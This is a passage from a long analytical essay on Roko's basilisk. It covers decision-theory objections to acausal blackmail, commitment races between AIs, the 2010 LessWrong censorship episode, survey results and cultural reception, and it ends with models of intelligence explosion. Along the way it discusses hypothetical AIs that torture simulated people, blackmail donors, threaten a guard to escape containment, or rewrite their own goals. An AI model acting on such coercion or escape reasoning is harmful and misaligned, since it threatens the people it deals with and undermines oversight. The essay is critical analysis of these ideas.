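| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

The refuser loses money too. When the rival demands $9, someone who accepted every offer would get $1 instead of an average of 56 cents, but a rival who knew this would always demand at least $9. Agreeing some of the time also helps when two honest people have slightly different ideas of fairness. If a rival believes that $5.50 is fair, the two still reach a deal about 91% of the time.

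The basilisk offers the people it threatens even less than this rival does, because it has no $10 to share. It only promises to withhold a punishment that would use up the AI's resources and that the AI would have no reason to carry out if it couldn't influence anyone. By the same principle, the AI should gain nothing from the threat, so the right probability of giving in is zero.

A defender of Roko could reply, as the 2015 discussion notes, that the AI might commit itself first. Alice gains nothing by committing to ignore Bob's threats if Bob has already committed to ignore her commitments. Humans are also poor at keeping such resolutions, and in ordinary life some people give in to blackmail and others do not. The objection is therefore weaker for people than for machines that can prove what their code will do. Roko's conclusion still does not follow from logical decision theory, because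 the theory gives the victim reasons to refuse and the AI reasons to threaten.

### Would a benevolent AI torture people?

Yudkowsky later wrote that it was obvious to him that no AI built to pursue humanity's coherent extrapolated volition would torture people for having heard of Roko's idea. Torture and blackmail go against most people's values, and more knowledge and reflection seem unlikely to change that.

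In reply, Roko's defender pointed out that Yudkowsky himself had endorsed the claim that two separate harms to different people are exactly twice as bad as one. If harms add up like this, a large enough number of very small ones, such as specks of dust in people's eyes, outweighs the torture of one person. An AI that reasoned this way might torment a few thousand donors to save 150,000 lives a day.

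Bensinger's side accepted the premise but not the conclusion. The principle doesn't determine how closely the builders of an AI should follow it, or how bad blackmail is. Roko's argument also requires torture to be the best means available, but the principle gives no reason to expect that a superintelligence would ever have to choose between torturing donors and letting many more people die.

Rewards would probably be better than punishment. One reader suggested a mild version of the basilisk in which helpers receive an income of $2 million instead of $1 million, or have streets named after them, and nobody suffers. If donors really could predict the AI's policies, many of them would respond to rewards as well. The cost K would also be much lower for a benevolent machine, because it wants people to be happy anyway and would have enough resources to give helpers a little more than the "fun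 and plenty" Roko imagined for everyone.

Anyone who expected an AI to torture its supporters would have an excellent reason to build a different one. Roko drew this conclusion himself, so it counts against his scenario without refuting his reasoning. However, careless or malicious people might build the AI anyway. Yudkowsky considered the part about benevolence a "red herring" and said he had been worried about the whole class of similar scenarios.

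An AI without good intentions could want to exist, since it can't achieve its goals otherwise. But without the assumption that the AI is benevolent, the argument doesn't show which AI donors should fear. Countless AIs with different goals are possible, and some would punish people for helping the others.

### Pascal's wager and the AI that punishes helpers

RationalWiki describes the basilisk as a futurist version of Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to act as if God exists, because a believer gains heaven if God does exist and loses only a finite amount of time and effort if not. A familiar objection is that many gods are possible, and some of them might punish people who worship the wrong one.

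The same objection applies to superintelligences. Let p be the probability that an AI will punish people who did not help, and q the probability that an AI will punish people who did. Suppose that either punishment does harm H, and that helping costs c. The expected losses are

helping: c + q × H

not helping: p × H

Helping to build the AI is better than not helping only if (p − q) × H is greater than c, where p is the probability of being punished for not helping, q is the probability of being punished for helping, H is the harm of the punishment, and c is what a person gives up by helping. If H is a billion units and both probabilities are one in a million, each choice carries an expected punishment of 1,000 units. These cancel, so the choices differ only by c, which makes helping worse.

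Now suppose that p is 1.2 in a million, q is still 1 in a million, and helping itself means a loss of 100 units. The expected loss is 1,200 from not helping and 1,100 from helping, so it is better to help. If the two probabilities are swapped, the expected loss is 1,000 from not helping and 1,300 from helping, so it is better not to help. The decision depends on a difference of 0.2 in a million between two probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

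Roko's defenders can argue that an AI that punishes people for not helping is more likely than one that punishes helpers. Punishing people for not helping is supposed to bring the AI into existence sooner, whereas punishing helpers seems to serve no purpose. This reply is stronger than it first appears, because Pascal's critics often rely on gods that nobody believes in.

But an AI could also have reasons to punish helpers. A machine with different goals might punish people who had supported its rival, and one whose builders valued caution might punish those who had rushed. Bensinger notes that rational agents have an incentive to punish blackmail attempts harshly, and an AI might also punish people who had given in to a blackmailer. These machines are as speculative as Roko's, and anyone arguing for helping needs evidence that they are less likely.

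A reader in the 2015 discussion imagined such AIs competing for support. "Roko's Judge" tortures people who do not help but also rewards those who do, so a rational donor prefers it to the basilisk. "Roko's Discounter" offers the same for as little as one cent. "Roko's Benefactor" drops the torture, and wins if most people prefer a world without torture. Another reader replied that the AIs could make any promise and keep none, so the most successful might be "Roko's Deceiver". If donors cannot tell these machines apart in advance, the competition is just a joke, but it still shows that Roko had no particular reason to pick the cruellest one.

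Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky introduced in 2007 and Bostrom developed in 2009, is a related puzzle that removes the infinite reward from Pascal's argument. A stranger makes a threat or promise so enormous that even a minute chance of its being true seems to justify handing over your wallet. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) applies the puzzle to a machine that only wants to make paperclips. Someone claims to control the infinitely large universe that contains the machine, and threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it hands over a few resources. The machine may comply even if it thinks there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance that the threat is credible. The paper suggests that such a machine might want to change its own goals to become immune to these threats.

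Anyone who obeys the basilisk because its punishment would be so terrible, however unlikely, is following a rule that would also make them hand over their money to any stranger who invented a terrible enough threat. The rule also requires contradictory actions when two strangers make opposite threats. Philosophers disagree about how to repair it. Some limit how much any outcome can count, while others argue that the more extravagant a claim is, the less probable we should consider it.

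These repairs don't justify ignoring every small risk. Astronomers have good evidence of how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and no comparable evidence that preparing for an impact makes one more likely. By contrast, there is no record from which to estimate the basilisk's probability, and no good reason to think that helping to build it makes a person safer.

### Simulated victims

The threat to punish simulations of dead donors assumes that the AI could reconstruct a person from the traces they left. One reader in 2015 asked how the AI would find a dead person's remains unless it could see into the past. Letters, photographs and forum posts might be enough to imitate someone's opinions and style, but many different minds could have left the same traces.

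The threat also assumes that you should fear the simulation's pain as your own. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a perfect copy of a person is that person. Someone who thinks it is not may still pity the copy as she would a stranger, but she would not fear for herself.

A common reply is that you might already be a simulation. Another reader described an AI locked in a secure computer that threatens to create and torture billions of copies of its guard, and says that the guard may be one of them. If a million copies have exactly the guard's current experiences, the chance of being the original would seem to be about one in a million. This reply avoids the question of whether a future copy would be you, but it still requires accurate copies. It also undermines the basilisk's purpose, because a simulation inside an existing AI cannot help create that AI.

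This objection is less general than the others because it does not apply to people who live long enough to meet the AI or who accept both assumptions.

### Retro-blackmail

Yudkowsky said in 2014 that there were further obstacles, which he withheld in case someone found a way around the ones he had described. Undisclosed objections cannot count for much, and some of the public ones depend on unfinished theories. Bensinger acknowledged in 2015 that nobody had formally shown which decision theories allow acausal blackmail and which prevent it.

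Soares and Fallenstein show why this is difficult by changing one detail of their virus case. In the new version, which they call retro-blackmail, the researcher obtains the trader's original source code, and the trader can then rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The trader should rewrite itself to refuse, because the researcher could predict this from the original code and would not release the virus.

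A CDT trader turns down the opportunity to make itself refuse to pay. It reasons that the researcher is studying a copy of its old code, and that nothing it does now can affect what the copy does. If the virus is coming anyway, the trader would rather be free to pay. It expects to lose $150 million if it makes itself refuse and $100 million if it does not, so it would pay as much as $49 million to avoid the change. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

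Choosing by policy is not enough to solve the problem. An updateless version of CDT refuses to pay in the original virus case but still pays in the retro-blackmail case, because it treats the copy's decision as independent of its own. The trader must also recognise that the same algorithm produces both decisions, so if it rewrites itself, the copy will too. Making this precise requires a theory of logical counterfactuals, an account of what would be true if a given algorithm produced a different output. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that no fully satisfactory such theory existed yet.

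Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it would be evidence for, is vulnerable in another way. A trader that follows this theory might face a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict whether the trader would pay if asked. She asks it for $100 million only if exactly one of these is true: there is a scandal, or the trader would pay. When asked, the trader reasons that paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, so it pays, even though paying cannot prevent one. This reasoning costs it about $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for a trader that refuses.

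Building an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would be a poor way to prevent the basilisk, because anyone who obtained the AI's source code could blackmail it.

### Commitment races

Refusing threats also becomes harder when several agents are making commitments at once, as Daniel Kokotajlo described in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considered agents that look only at the expected consequences of their choices, not at how the situation came about. He called them both "bullies" and "cowards" because they make threats whenever threats seem likely to work and give in to credible threats from others.

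Such agents have a reason to commit themselves as early as possible. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other has to swerve. If both do it at once, they crash. An AI may be able to alter its code to bind itself far more firmly than a person can, and it may do so before thinking carefully about the result.

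Good intentions might not prevent this. Kokotajlo imagined two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely but adopt slightly different mathematical definitions of a fair bargain. When they meet years later, each judges the other's demands excessive by its own definition. Neither can back down, so they fight an all-out war.

Which agent is "early" in such a race depends on which one learns about the other's commitments before making its own, not on calendar dates. A machine that does not exist yet could therefore win against people alive today if they could predict it accurately.

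Yudkowsky offered his ultimatum strategy as an answer to commitment races, which he thought occur only between agents who "act like idiots" when they face a committed opponent. Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's example into a general theory and doubted that a good solution existed even in principle.

Refusing to give in to threats removes a rival's motive for making them only if the rival responds to incentives. A rival that has already bound itself to punish refusal will do so even if it gains nothing. DiGiovanni adds that updateless agents still have an incentive to limit how far their decisions depend on one another's, and that there is no strong reason to expect AIs to arrive at the same idea of fairness. But he thinks intelligent agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict.

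Some researchers now look for ways to make such conflicts less harmful without first deciding who is right. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes changes to bargaining strategies that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. Suppose that two AIs each lock in a demand for 60% of a disputed resource before learning of the other's demand. They cannot both get 60%, but they could have agreed in advance to simulate any fight and accept the simulated result, which would spare them the damage of a real one. AIs or their developers may not adopt such agreements.

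The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems. Its *Summer Update 2026* reports that the agenda followed a February workshop on how AI companies could make these agreements more likely. CLR had also planned to hire someone in 2026 whose work would include coordinating an "acausal safety research community". A small field therefore studies problems related to Roko's, but mainly to understand how powerful AIs will treat each other.

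### Why the open problems do not rescue Roko's version

In all these cases, at least one side has detailed and reliable information about the other. The researcher in the virus case has the trader's code, and the driver in Chicken can see the steering wheel go out of the window. Roko's donors have no comparable information about the AI. Even if someone proved that agents using updateless decision theory must give in to certain threats, a donor could not use the proof to predict what an unwritten program will do. She would be equally afraid whether or not the AI was going to punish her, so d would still be zero.

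Such a proof would also be a reason to doubt the theory. Supporters of logical decision theories recommend them largely because agents who follow them do better than those who follow CDT. If anyone could extort money from agents who follow a logical decision theory, designers would have good reason to look for another theory.

Nobody can prove that an AI will never commit itself to punishing people, even if it gains nothing by doing so. But such an AI might equally commit itself to punishing those who helped create it. A donor who cannot tell which group it will punish cannot make herself safer by obeying.

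A future AI's developers are the people most likely to know its code well enough to predict its policies. If they found that it was going to torture them for working too slowly, they could change the code.

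## 2010–2026: how the basilisk became famous

Roko's post might have been forgotten if Yudkowsky had not replied to it. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, LessWrong users often posted wild extrapolations from the site's ideas, and other readers usually voted them down and forgot them. On 24 July 2010, the day after Roko's post, Yudkowsky posted an angry reply, partly in capital letters, that included the line "Listen to me very closely, you idiot."

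He argued that a distant superintelligence has a motive to carry out blackmail only if somebody thinks about it in sufficient detail, so people should not do so. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew enough to be in danger, and wasn't sure that he did himself. He also thought the obvious solution was to accept beneficial acausal trades (bargains between parties who can only predict each other) and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail, though nobody had yet proved formally that this worked.

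Yudkowsky was angry that Roko had posted the idea on a public website even though Roko thought it might get people tortured for thinking about it. "You have to be really clever to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought," Yudkowsky wrote, and he was disheartened that someone could be that clever and still not keep quiet.

Within four hours, he had deleted the post and the whole discussion. He left a notice saying that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He added that this would be reason enough to remove it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case". He banned all further comments on the topic.

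Roko left the site and deleted everything he had written there. When he came back briefly a few months later, he wrote that he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas" or followed the link that first led him to the singularity. He still gave the harm a probability of around 1 in 500. Another user protested against the ban by threatening to make a global catastrophe slightly more likely each time a moderator censored a post. The user would do this by sending right-wing bloggers e-mails that might help harmful regulation pass. Yudkowsky didn't give in, which was consistent with his advice about blackmail.

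### A name from science fiction

One of the first commenters had noticed that the idea resembled "BLIT", a 1988 short story by the British writer David Langford. In the story, a terrorist named Robbo sprays a stencilled image called the Parrot on walls. The image exploits a flaw in the human mind and kills anyone who sees it clearly, much as bad data can crash a computer. The secret file on these images has the code word "BASILISK". Robbo protects himself with goggles that break up the picture. Four of the policemen who catch him die when they look at his stencil. In his cell, he can't stop his brain from piecing together the fragments he has glimpsed, and the Parrot kills him too.

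For some months, people on LessWrong called Roko's post "the Forbidden Post". The user cousin_it first wrote "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011, and the name became a popular search term only in late 2012. The name makes the idea sound more dangerous than Roko claimed, because Langford's image kills everyone who sees it, whereas Roko's AI would spare readers who gave enough. Readers can also look for a mistake in Roko's argument, but reasoning doesn't protect anyone from Langford's image.

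### How RationalWiki filled the gap

LessWrong's moderators periodically searched the site for mentions of the basilisk and removed them, leaving pages full of "comment deleted". According to RationalWiki, most of the censored discussion consisted of counterarguments, so the ban hid the material most likely to reassure frightened readers. Some of these readers e-mailed RationalWiki's editors for help, because it was almost the only site discussing the idea. Partly in response, the editors created a separate article on the basilisk, with a section of advice for worried readers. One editor later wrote that no such e-mails had arrived since the article was created.

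RationalWiki's first account was much less careful. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage to its article on LessWrong. The editor described an idea so horrible that LessWrong had to censor it to protect people's sanity, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." The editor inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments, and the ban made it hard for LessWrong users to correct the mistake on their own site. The Alignment Forum, LessWrong's companion site for technical work on AI safety, reproduces the passage.

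RationalWiki's editors also thought that Roko was promoting Yudkowsky's AI project, when he was criticising it. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Bensinger traces how this error spread. RationalWiki called the basilisk "an argument used" to persuade people to accept certain ideas about the singularity or even donate money to them, but gave no example of anyone using it that way. Other websites then repeated the claim. Business Insider summarised the moral as a warning that robots will kill people who don't help them.

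Bensinger attributes the mistake to confusing a conditional statement with an argument. Roko's claim about what such an AI would do could be a reason to donate or a reason not to build it. Roko meant it as a reason not to build it, but the retellings said he was arguing for donations. Bensinger considers the difference serious because using a bad argument to extort money is much worse than owning a website where someone once posted a bad argument.

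### Slate, Reddit and xkcd

In July 2014, *Slate* brought the story to a much larger audience with an article by David Auerbach titled "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach explained that the basilisk posed no threat to people who rejected the theories behind it, but that for anyone committed to timeless decision theory, thinking about the AI's offer would make the blackmail more likely. He recognised that Yudkowsky censored the topic because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he expected the basilisk to exist. But he wrote that at least some LessWrong members believed all the premises, and he quoted a friend who called belief in the basilisk a "referendum on autism". Bensinger objected that Auerbach had not established how many of the forum's users believed in it, if any did.

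Yudkowsky explained himself on Reddit a few weeks later. He said he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko, in shock that someone who thought they had invented such an idea would immediately publish it. He had never thought Roko's own scenario might be right, but he had automatically generalised it to a whole class of similar scenarios and feared that somebody might find a version that survived the obvious objections.

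Yudkowsky regarded that whole class as potential information hazards, which are risks that arise from the spread of true information. Instructions for making a dangerous weapon can create such a risk, and so can a description that triggers someone's anxiety disorder. He reasoned that nobody could benefit from reading about the basilisk, so even a very small chance of harm justified removing Roko's post. He compared the post to the graffiti in Langford's story, where the villains paint basilisks on walls and decent people try to erase them.

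This defence is weakest in its claim that the post could not benefit anyone. Roko was warning about a flaw in coherent extrapolated volition, the goal Yudkowsky had proposed for a superintelligence. If he had been right, the people designing such a machine would have needed to know. The defence works better as a complaint that Roko should have told them privately.

Yudkowsky gave his explanation four years after the event, but it fits most of what he wrote in 2010, when he advised people to ignore blackmail and doubted that anyone knew enough to be at risk. It is therefore wrong to say he banned the argument because he thought it was true. But he had also written that Roko's post "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things" and that he only hoped its claims were false. People who read those words and then saw moderators deleting every reply could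 reasonably infer that the forum's founder believed the threat. He admitted in 2014 that he should have made it absolutely clear that he did not.

In November 2014, the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk in the caption that appears when readers hover over a cartoon about the AI-box experiment, a game in which one player pretends to be an AI and tries to talk the other into releasing it. Yudkowsky joked that superintelligences evidently do simulate people who talk about the basilisk, and condemn them to an eternity of forum posts about it. He also called removing the post "a huge mistake". LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015, after a little over five years, and published its own page about the basilisk.

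### Why the ban backfired

The deletion is now a standard example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress information draws attention to it. The effect is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. The idea was more tempting because it was forbidden, and people could enjoy frightening their friends with it.

Bensinger thought the ban was a bad strategy whether or not the argument could be repaired. He argued that if it could, Yudkowsky should not have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public, and that otherwise, continuing the ban taught nobody how to handle real information hazards. Bostrom gave similar advice in his typology of such hazards, writing that in many cases "the best response is no response" and people should carry on as if the hazard did not exist.

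A reader who replied to Bensinger doubted that censorship usually fails, since nobody hears about the cases where it works. On Reddit, moderators can remove a comment without telling its author, who still sees it. The reader cited a large Reddit forum about technology where a program deleted every post about the carmaker Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Another reader thought active users would soon notice that nobody was replying to them. If the first reader was right, the ban on the basilisk failed mainly because it was so public. Yudkowsky insulted the post's author, announced the ban and removed a discussion that many people had already seen.

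Some people suspected that Yudkowsky had wanted the publicity. One of Bensinger's readers argued that someone as clever as Yudkowsky must have foreseen the result. Bensinger thought it much more likely that he had lost his temper. Another reader pointed out that LessWrong carried no advertising and that the attention it got was almost entirely bad.

### How many people believed it

There is little direct evidence from 2010. Roko mentioned one person at the Singularity Institute who had terrible nightmares, and Yudkowsky wrote that the post had harmed "at least some readers" without saying how many. RationalWiki reports that some commenters complained that just reading the post had put them in greater danger, though the same discussion also contained extensive refutations. It also mentions users who tried to figure out how to erase all traces of themselves so that no AI could reconstruct them.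 Michael Anissimov, the institute's former advocacy director, wrote in 2013 that people were foolish not to take the idea seriously.

Gwern, a well-known contributor to LessWrong, thought that only a few users took the basilisk very seriously. He found it funny that outsiders described the believers so confidently when they knew none and were arguing with people who didn't believe in it. In a discussion of the *Slate* article, another user guessed that fewer than ten people believed the argument, and that a somewhat larger group avoided the subject just in case, because of Yudkowsky's reaction.

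A 2016 survey of LessWrong's current and former readers included a section on the basilisk. Of those who answered the question, 73% knew what the thought experiment was. Most of those who gave an opinion on the argument thought it was wrong.

| Is Roko's argument correct? | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 75 | 5.1% |
| Yes, but its conclusions do not apply for other reasons | 339 | 23.1% |
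| No | 1,055 | 71.8% |

The 5% in the first row surprised the survey's organiser, who had expected no more than a couple of per cent. Some of these people were probably joking or careless, as in nearly every survey. Eight of the 75 had just said they didn't know what the argument was. Believers may also have skipped the question out of embarrassment, although only eight people skipped the first basilisk question and then answered the next section.

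More people had felt uneasy than believed the argument. About 9% said they had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, and another 12% said they had, but only because they worry about everything. A separate question asked for the longest time they had spent worrying, and 804 people gave an answer other than "I haven't". Of these, 711 had worried for an hour or less, and eight for more than a month. Only 331 people had reported any anxiety, so some of the 804 may have counted time spent thinking about the puzzle rather than worrying.

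The organiser also tested the remark about autism. Autistic respondents were more likely to have felt anxious about the basilisk, but the increase was much larger among respondents with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder. This suggests the idea mainly troubles people who are already prone to persistent unwanted thoughts.

Critics had accused MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, of profiting from the fear. Respondents who thought the argument was correct were about twice as likely to have donated to MIRI as other respondents. But their donations totalled only about $6,600, around 5% of all donations reported, which matches their share of the respondents. The survey's organiser suspected that people who can worry about the basilisk tend to worry about AI in general and donate for that reason. He also warned that a single false answer could distort the figures.

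RationalWiki points out that the participants were self-selected, so the survey cannot show how common these views were among all LessWrong readers. It also took place six years after the post, long enough for people to have read the objections. Even so, the results do not support the claim that the forum accepted Roko's argument. They also show how much influence the critics had, since about as many respondents had first read the argument on RationalWiki as in Roko's post (20% each), and only 4% had learned about it from a news article.

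Some readers regretted the effect on the site. One respondent quoted in the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* thought people had focused so much on how ridiculous the basilisk was that they stopped thinking about more plausible ideas involving acausal trade. Another complained that the basilisk presented a "Rational Devil" to go with the superintelligent "Rational Messiah".

### Musk, Grimes and "the singularity"

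In 2015, the Canadian musician Grimes included a character called Rococo Basilisk in the video for her song "Flesh Without Blood". The name is a pun on Roko's basilisk and Rococo, the ornate eighteenth-century style. Grimes described the character as doomed to eternal torture by an AI, but "also kind of like Marie Antoinette". In 2018, Elon Musk thought of the same pun, searched for it online and found she had already used it. He contacted her on Twitter, and Grimes said he was the first person in three years to understand the joke. That May, they attended the Met Gala, a fashion event in New York, as a couple.

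Celebrity reporters now had to explain acausal blackmail in a paragraph, and many of them used "the singularity" as a shortcut. Sophie Ward wrote in The Conversation that Roko had asked what we should do if we are certain that AI will reach "the singularity", becoming self-aware and eventually all-powerful. In her account, we would guarantee our obsolescence if we helped the machine and risk eternal punishment if we didn't.

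Roko had meant an intelligence explosion. Ward's definition resembles Vinge's idea of machines that "wake up", but it leaves out the runaway improvement and the limit on prediction. It also turns Roko's possibility into a certainty, which removes the option of not building the AI. Readers who first met both ideas in such an article could easily conclude that anyone who expected a singularity should also fear the basilisk.

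The HBO comedy *Silicon Valley* used the same version in a 2018 episode, in which a programmer agrees to work on an AI because "our digital overlords" will punish those who did not help them to power. Later that year, Grimes released another song inspired by the basilisk, "We Appreciate Power". According to the press release, future AI overlords would be less likely to delete the offspring of people who listened to it.

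### Implicit religion and hyperstition

*Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), by the anthropologist Beth Singler, is the most detailed academic study of the episode. Singler examines what the thought experiment owed to older religious arguments and how the community reacted to it. Her sources include Roko's deleted post, Yudkowsky's replies, the pages on LessWrong and RationalWiki, the *Slate* article, Langford's story, and threads from a Reddit forum where people proposed ways to defeat the basilisk.

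Singler concluded that expecting the singularity to be a being with its own intentions can be implicit religion, a term for commitments that take a religious form among people who don't consider them religious. She found this striking in a community that said it wanted to perfect human rationality and mocked believers in God as "Goddists". Her phrasing also shows how much the meaning of "singularity" had changed, from an event, as Good's successors used it, to the machine that passes judgement.

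The resemblance is real, since the story includes an all-powerful judge, a hell, and a sin that people can commit only after hearing the message. But it helps explain why the story spread more than it shows what LessWrong users believed. People can repeat a story because it is frightening without believing it, and most of the survey's respondents rejected the argument. Singler's conclusion applies best to the minority who were afraid.

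Other writers have called the basilisk a "hyperstition", a word the British philosopher Nick Land coined in 1995 from "hyper" and "superstition". It means an idea that makes itself real because people believe it or act on it. For example, a rumour that a bank will fail can make its customers withdraw their money and cause the failure. The basilisk would work like this if people built the AI because they were afraid of it, but there is no good evidence that anyone has done so. Yudkowsky's warning about the idea did partly fulfil itself, because treating the post as dangerous made it famous and led far more people to worry about it.

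### A shorthand for what AI builders believe

The basilisk returned to the news in July 2025, when Christopher Beam reported in the *New York Times* that Ziz LaSota had been preoccupied with it. LaSota, a former LessWrong commenter, is the central figure of a small breakaway group known as the Zizians. Prosecutors have charged several people associated with the group over a series of killings. Beam quoted a blog post in which LaSota described coming to believe that anyone who "persisted in trying to save the world" would be tortured by a coalition of unfriendly AIs. This is nearly the reverse of Roko's scenario, in which a benevolent AI punishes people for doing too little. The post shows that such ideas seriously disturbed at least one person, but not that they motivated any of the alleged crimes.

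By 2026, essayists were using the basilisk as shorthand for the beliefs of people who build AI. In Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), Albert Burneko discussed two engineers at the AI company Anthropic who had publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. One of them had resigned, but Burneko observed that most people in the industry who made such predictions kept working on it. He argued that they wanted the public to accept AI as inevitable and discuss only how to build it. In his view, the basilisk's "basic trick" is also to persuade people to give up the idea that they can choose their future.

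That is a fair criticism of the popular version, in which the machine is coming anyway and the only question is whether you helped. But Roko concluded that people should refuse to build the AI, which is close to Burneko's position. The comparison with the engineers is weaker, because they feared human extinction rather than punishment for failing to help. People who fear AI may also go on building it for money, out of ambition, or because they think a competitor would be more careless. Burneko doesn't identify anyone who builds AI because they fear the basilisk.

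## 2010–2026: when self-improvement would run away

In his 2010 paper *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers stated a version of the premise missing from Good's argument, that each improvement must leave the next one at least as easy to make. He thought academics had mostly ignored the subject, perhaps because it sounded speculative. He set the argument out in steps so that opponents would have to say which one they rejected.

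### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" was his term for a superintelligence, which would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
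3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument doesn't need forecasts as bold as Good's. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war.

Chalmers supported the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should manage it much faster. The second premise depends on the method they use. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents have no obvious way to improve it to produce geniuses, and a more accurate simulation of a brain is still the same brain. But the makers of a program or a learning process can usually improve it. The leading AI systems of 2026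 came from learning processes that their developers keep extending, so the second premise looks stronger now than in 2010.

The third premise rests on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, fifty generations multiply intelligence by 117. If each gain is instead half the previous one, intelligence levels off, as in the earlier example of Good's machines.

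Chalmers sorted the possible obstacles into three groups. Structural obstacles would prevent the machines from improving far. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence or unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or each gain might be smaller than the last. Correlation obstacles would make the improvement uninteresting, because machines might get better at designing machines without getting better at science, war or anything else people care about. Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, include disasters, shortages of energy or money, a lack of desire to build successors, and deliberate prevention.

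He thought an explosion would most likely fail to happen because people didn't want one or deliberately prevented it, though he was far from sure that anyone would stop it. When he raised the possibility of prevention at West Point, the US military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not try to prevent such research, because a foreign power might then get there first.

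Of the structural obstacles, Chalmers took diminishing returns most seriously. He replied that small differences in ability can have very large effects: the gap between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, but Turing helped to design the computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. This comparison shows that a small lead can matter a lot at one moment, but not that the next advance will be as easy as the last, as the proportionality thesis requires. In 2012 Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none of the 27 authors who had commented on his paper for a special issue had concentrated on this thesis.

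### From a ratio to a number

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined the rate of improvement as optimisation power, the effort put into improving a system, divided by recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) objected that Bostrom gave no units for either and had not considered that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence. If both rise in proportion to intelligence, their ratio stays constant and intelligence grows only linearly.

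A single number, the returns parameter r, can replace the ratio. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) explain the idea with an imaginary data centre that has just enough chips to run one AI researcher. The researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers.

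Suppose the second doubling takes six papers, which two researchers need three months to write. If the third takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down. Suppose instead that the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish in a month and a half, the third doubling takes about five weeks, and the infinite series of doublings fits into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second case the workforce grows faster than the number of papers each doubling takes.

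The dividing line is the case in which each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the one before. To express this as a number, let r be the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency S then depends on cumulative effort E as

S = Eʳ

To double S, researchers must multiply E by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore also takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the last. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, the workforce has meanwhile doubled, so

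time for one doubling ÷ time for the doubling before = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before. All the doublings together take 1 ÷ (1 − 0.891), or about 9.2 times as long as the first, so growth is hyperbolic. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before, and the total time has no limit. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take a month.

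| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 85 years |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 1.19 times | 25 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.89 times | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.71 times | 3.3 months |

The first row is Benthall's linear growth. An r of exactly 1 gives steady exponential growth, and any r above 1 gives an explosion.

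The threshold matters less in the short run than these labels suggest. Even at r = 0.7, if the first doubling took one month, there would be five doublings within ten months, a gain of about 30 times. Eth and Davidson compare this very roughly with what the best AI systems now gain in a year from software, better chips and higher spending combined. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that even an explosion would be temporary, because computational and physical limits must eventually push r below 1.

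### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software efficiency has improved with how fast cumulative human research effort has grown. If efficiency doubles every year and cumulative effort doubles every two years, r is 2. Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several fields, most of them from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

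| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Programs that test whether logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a standard method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

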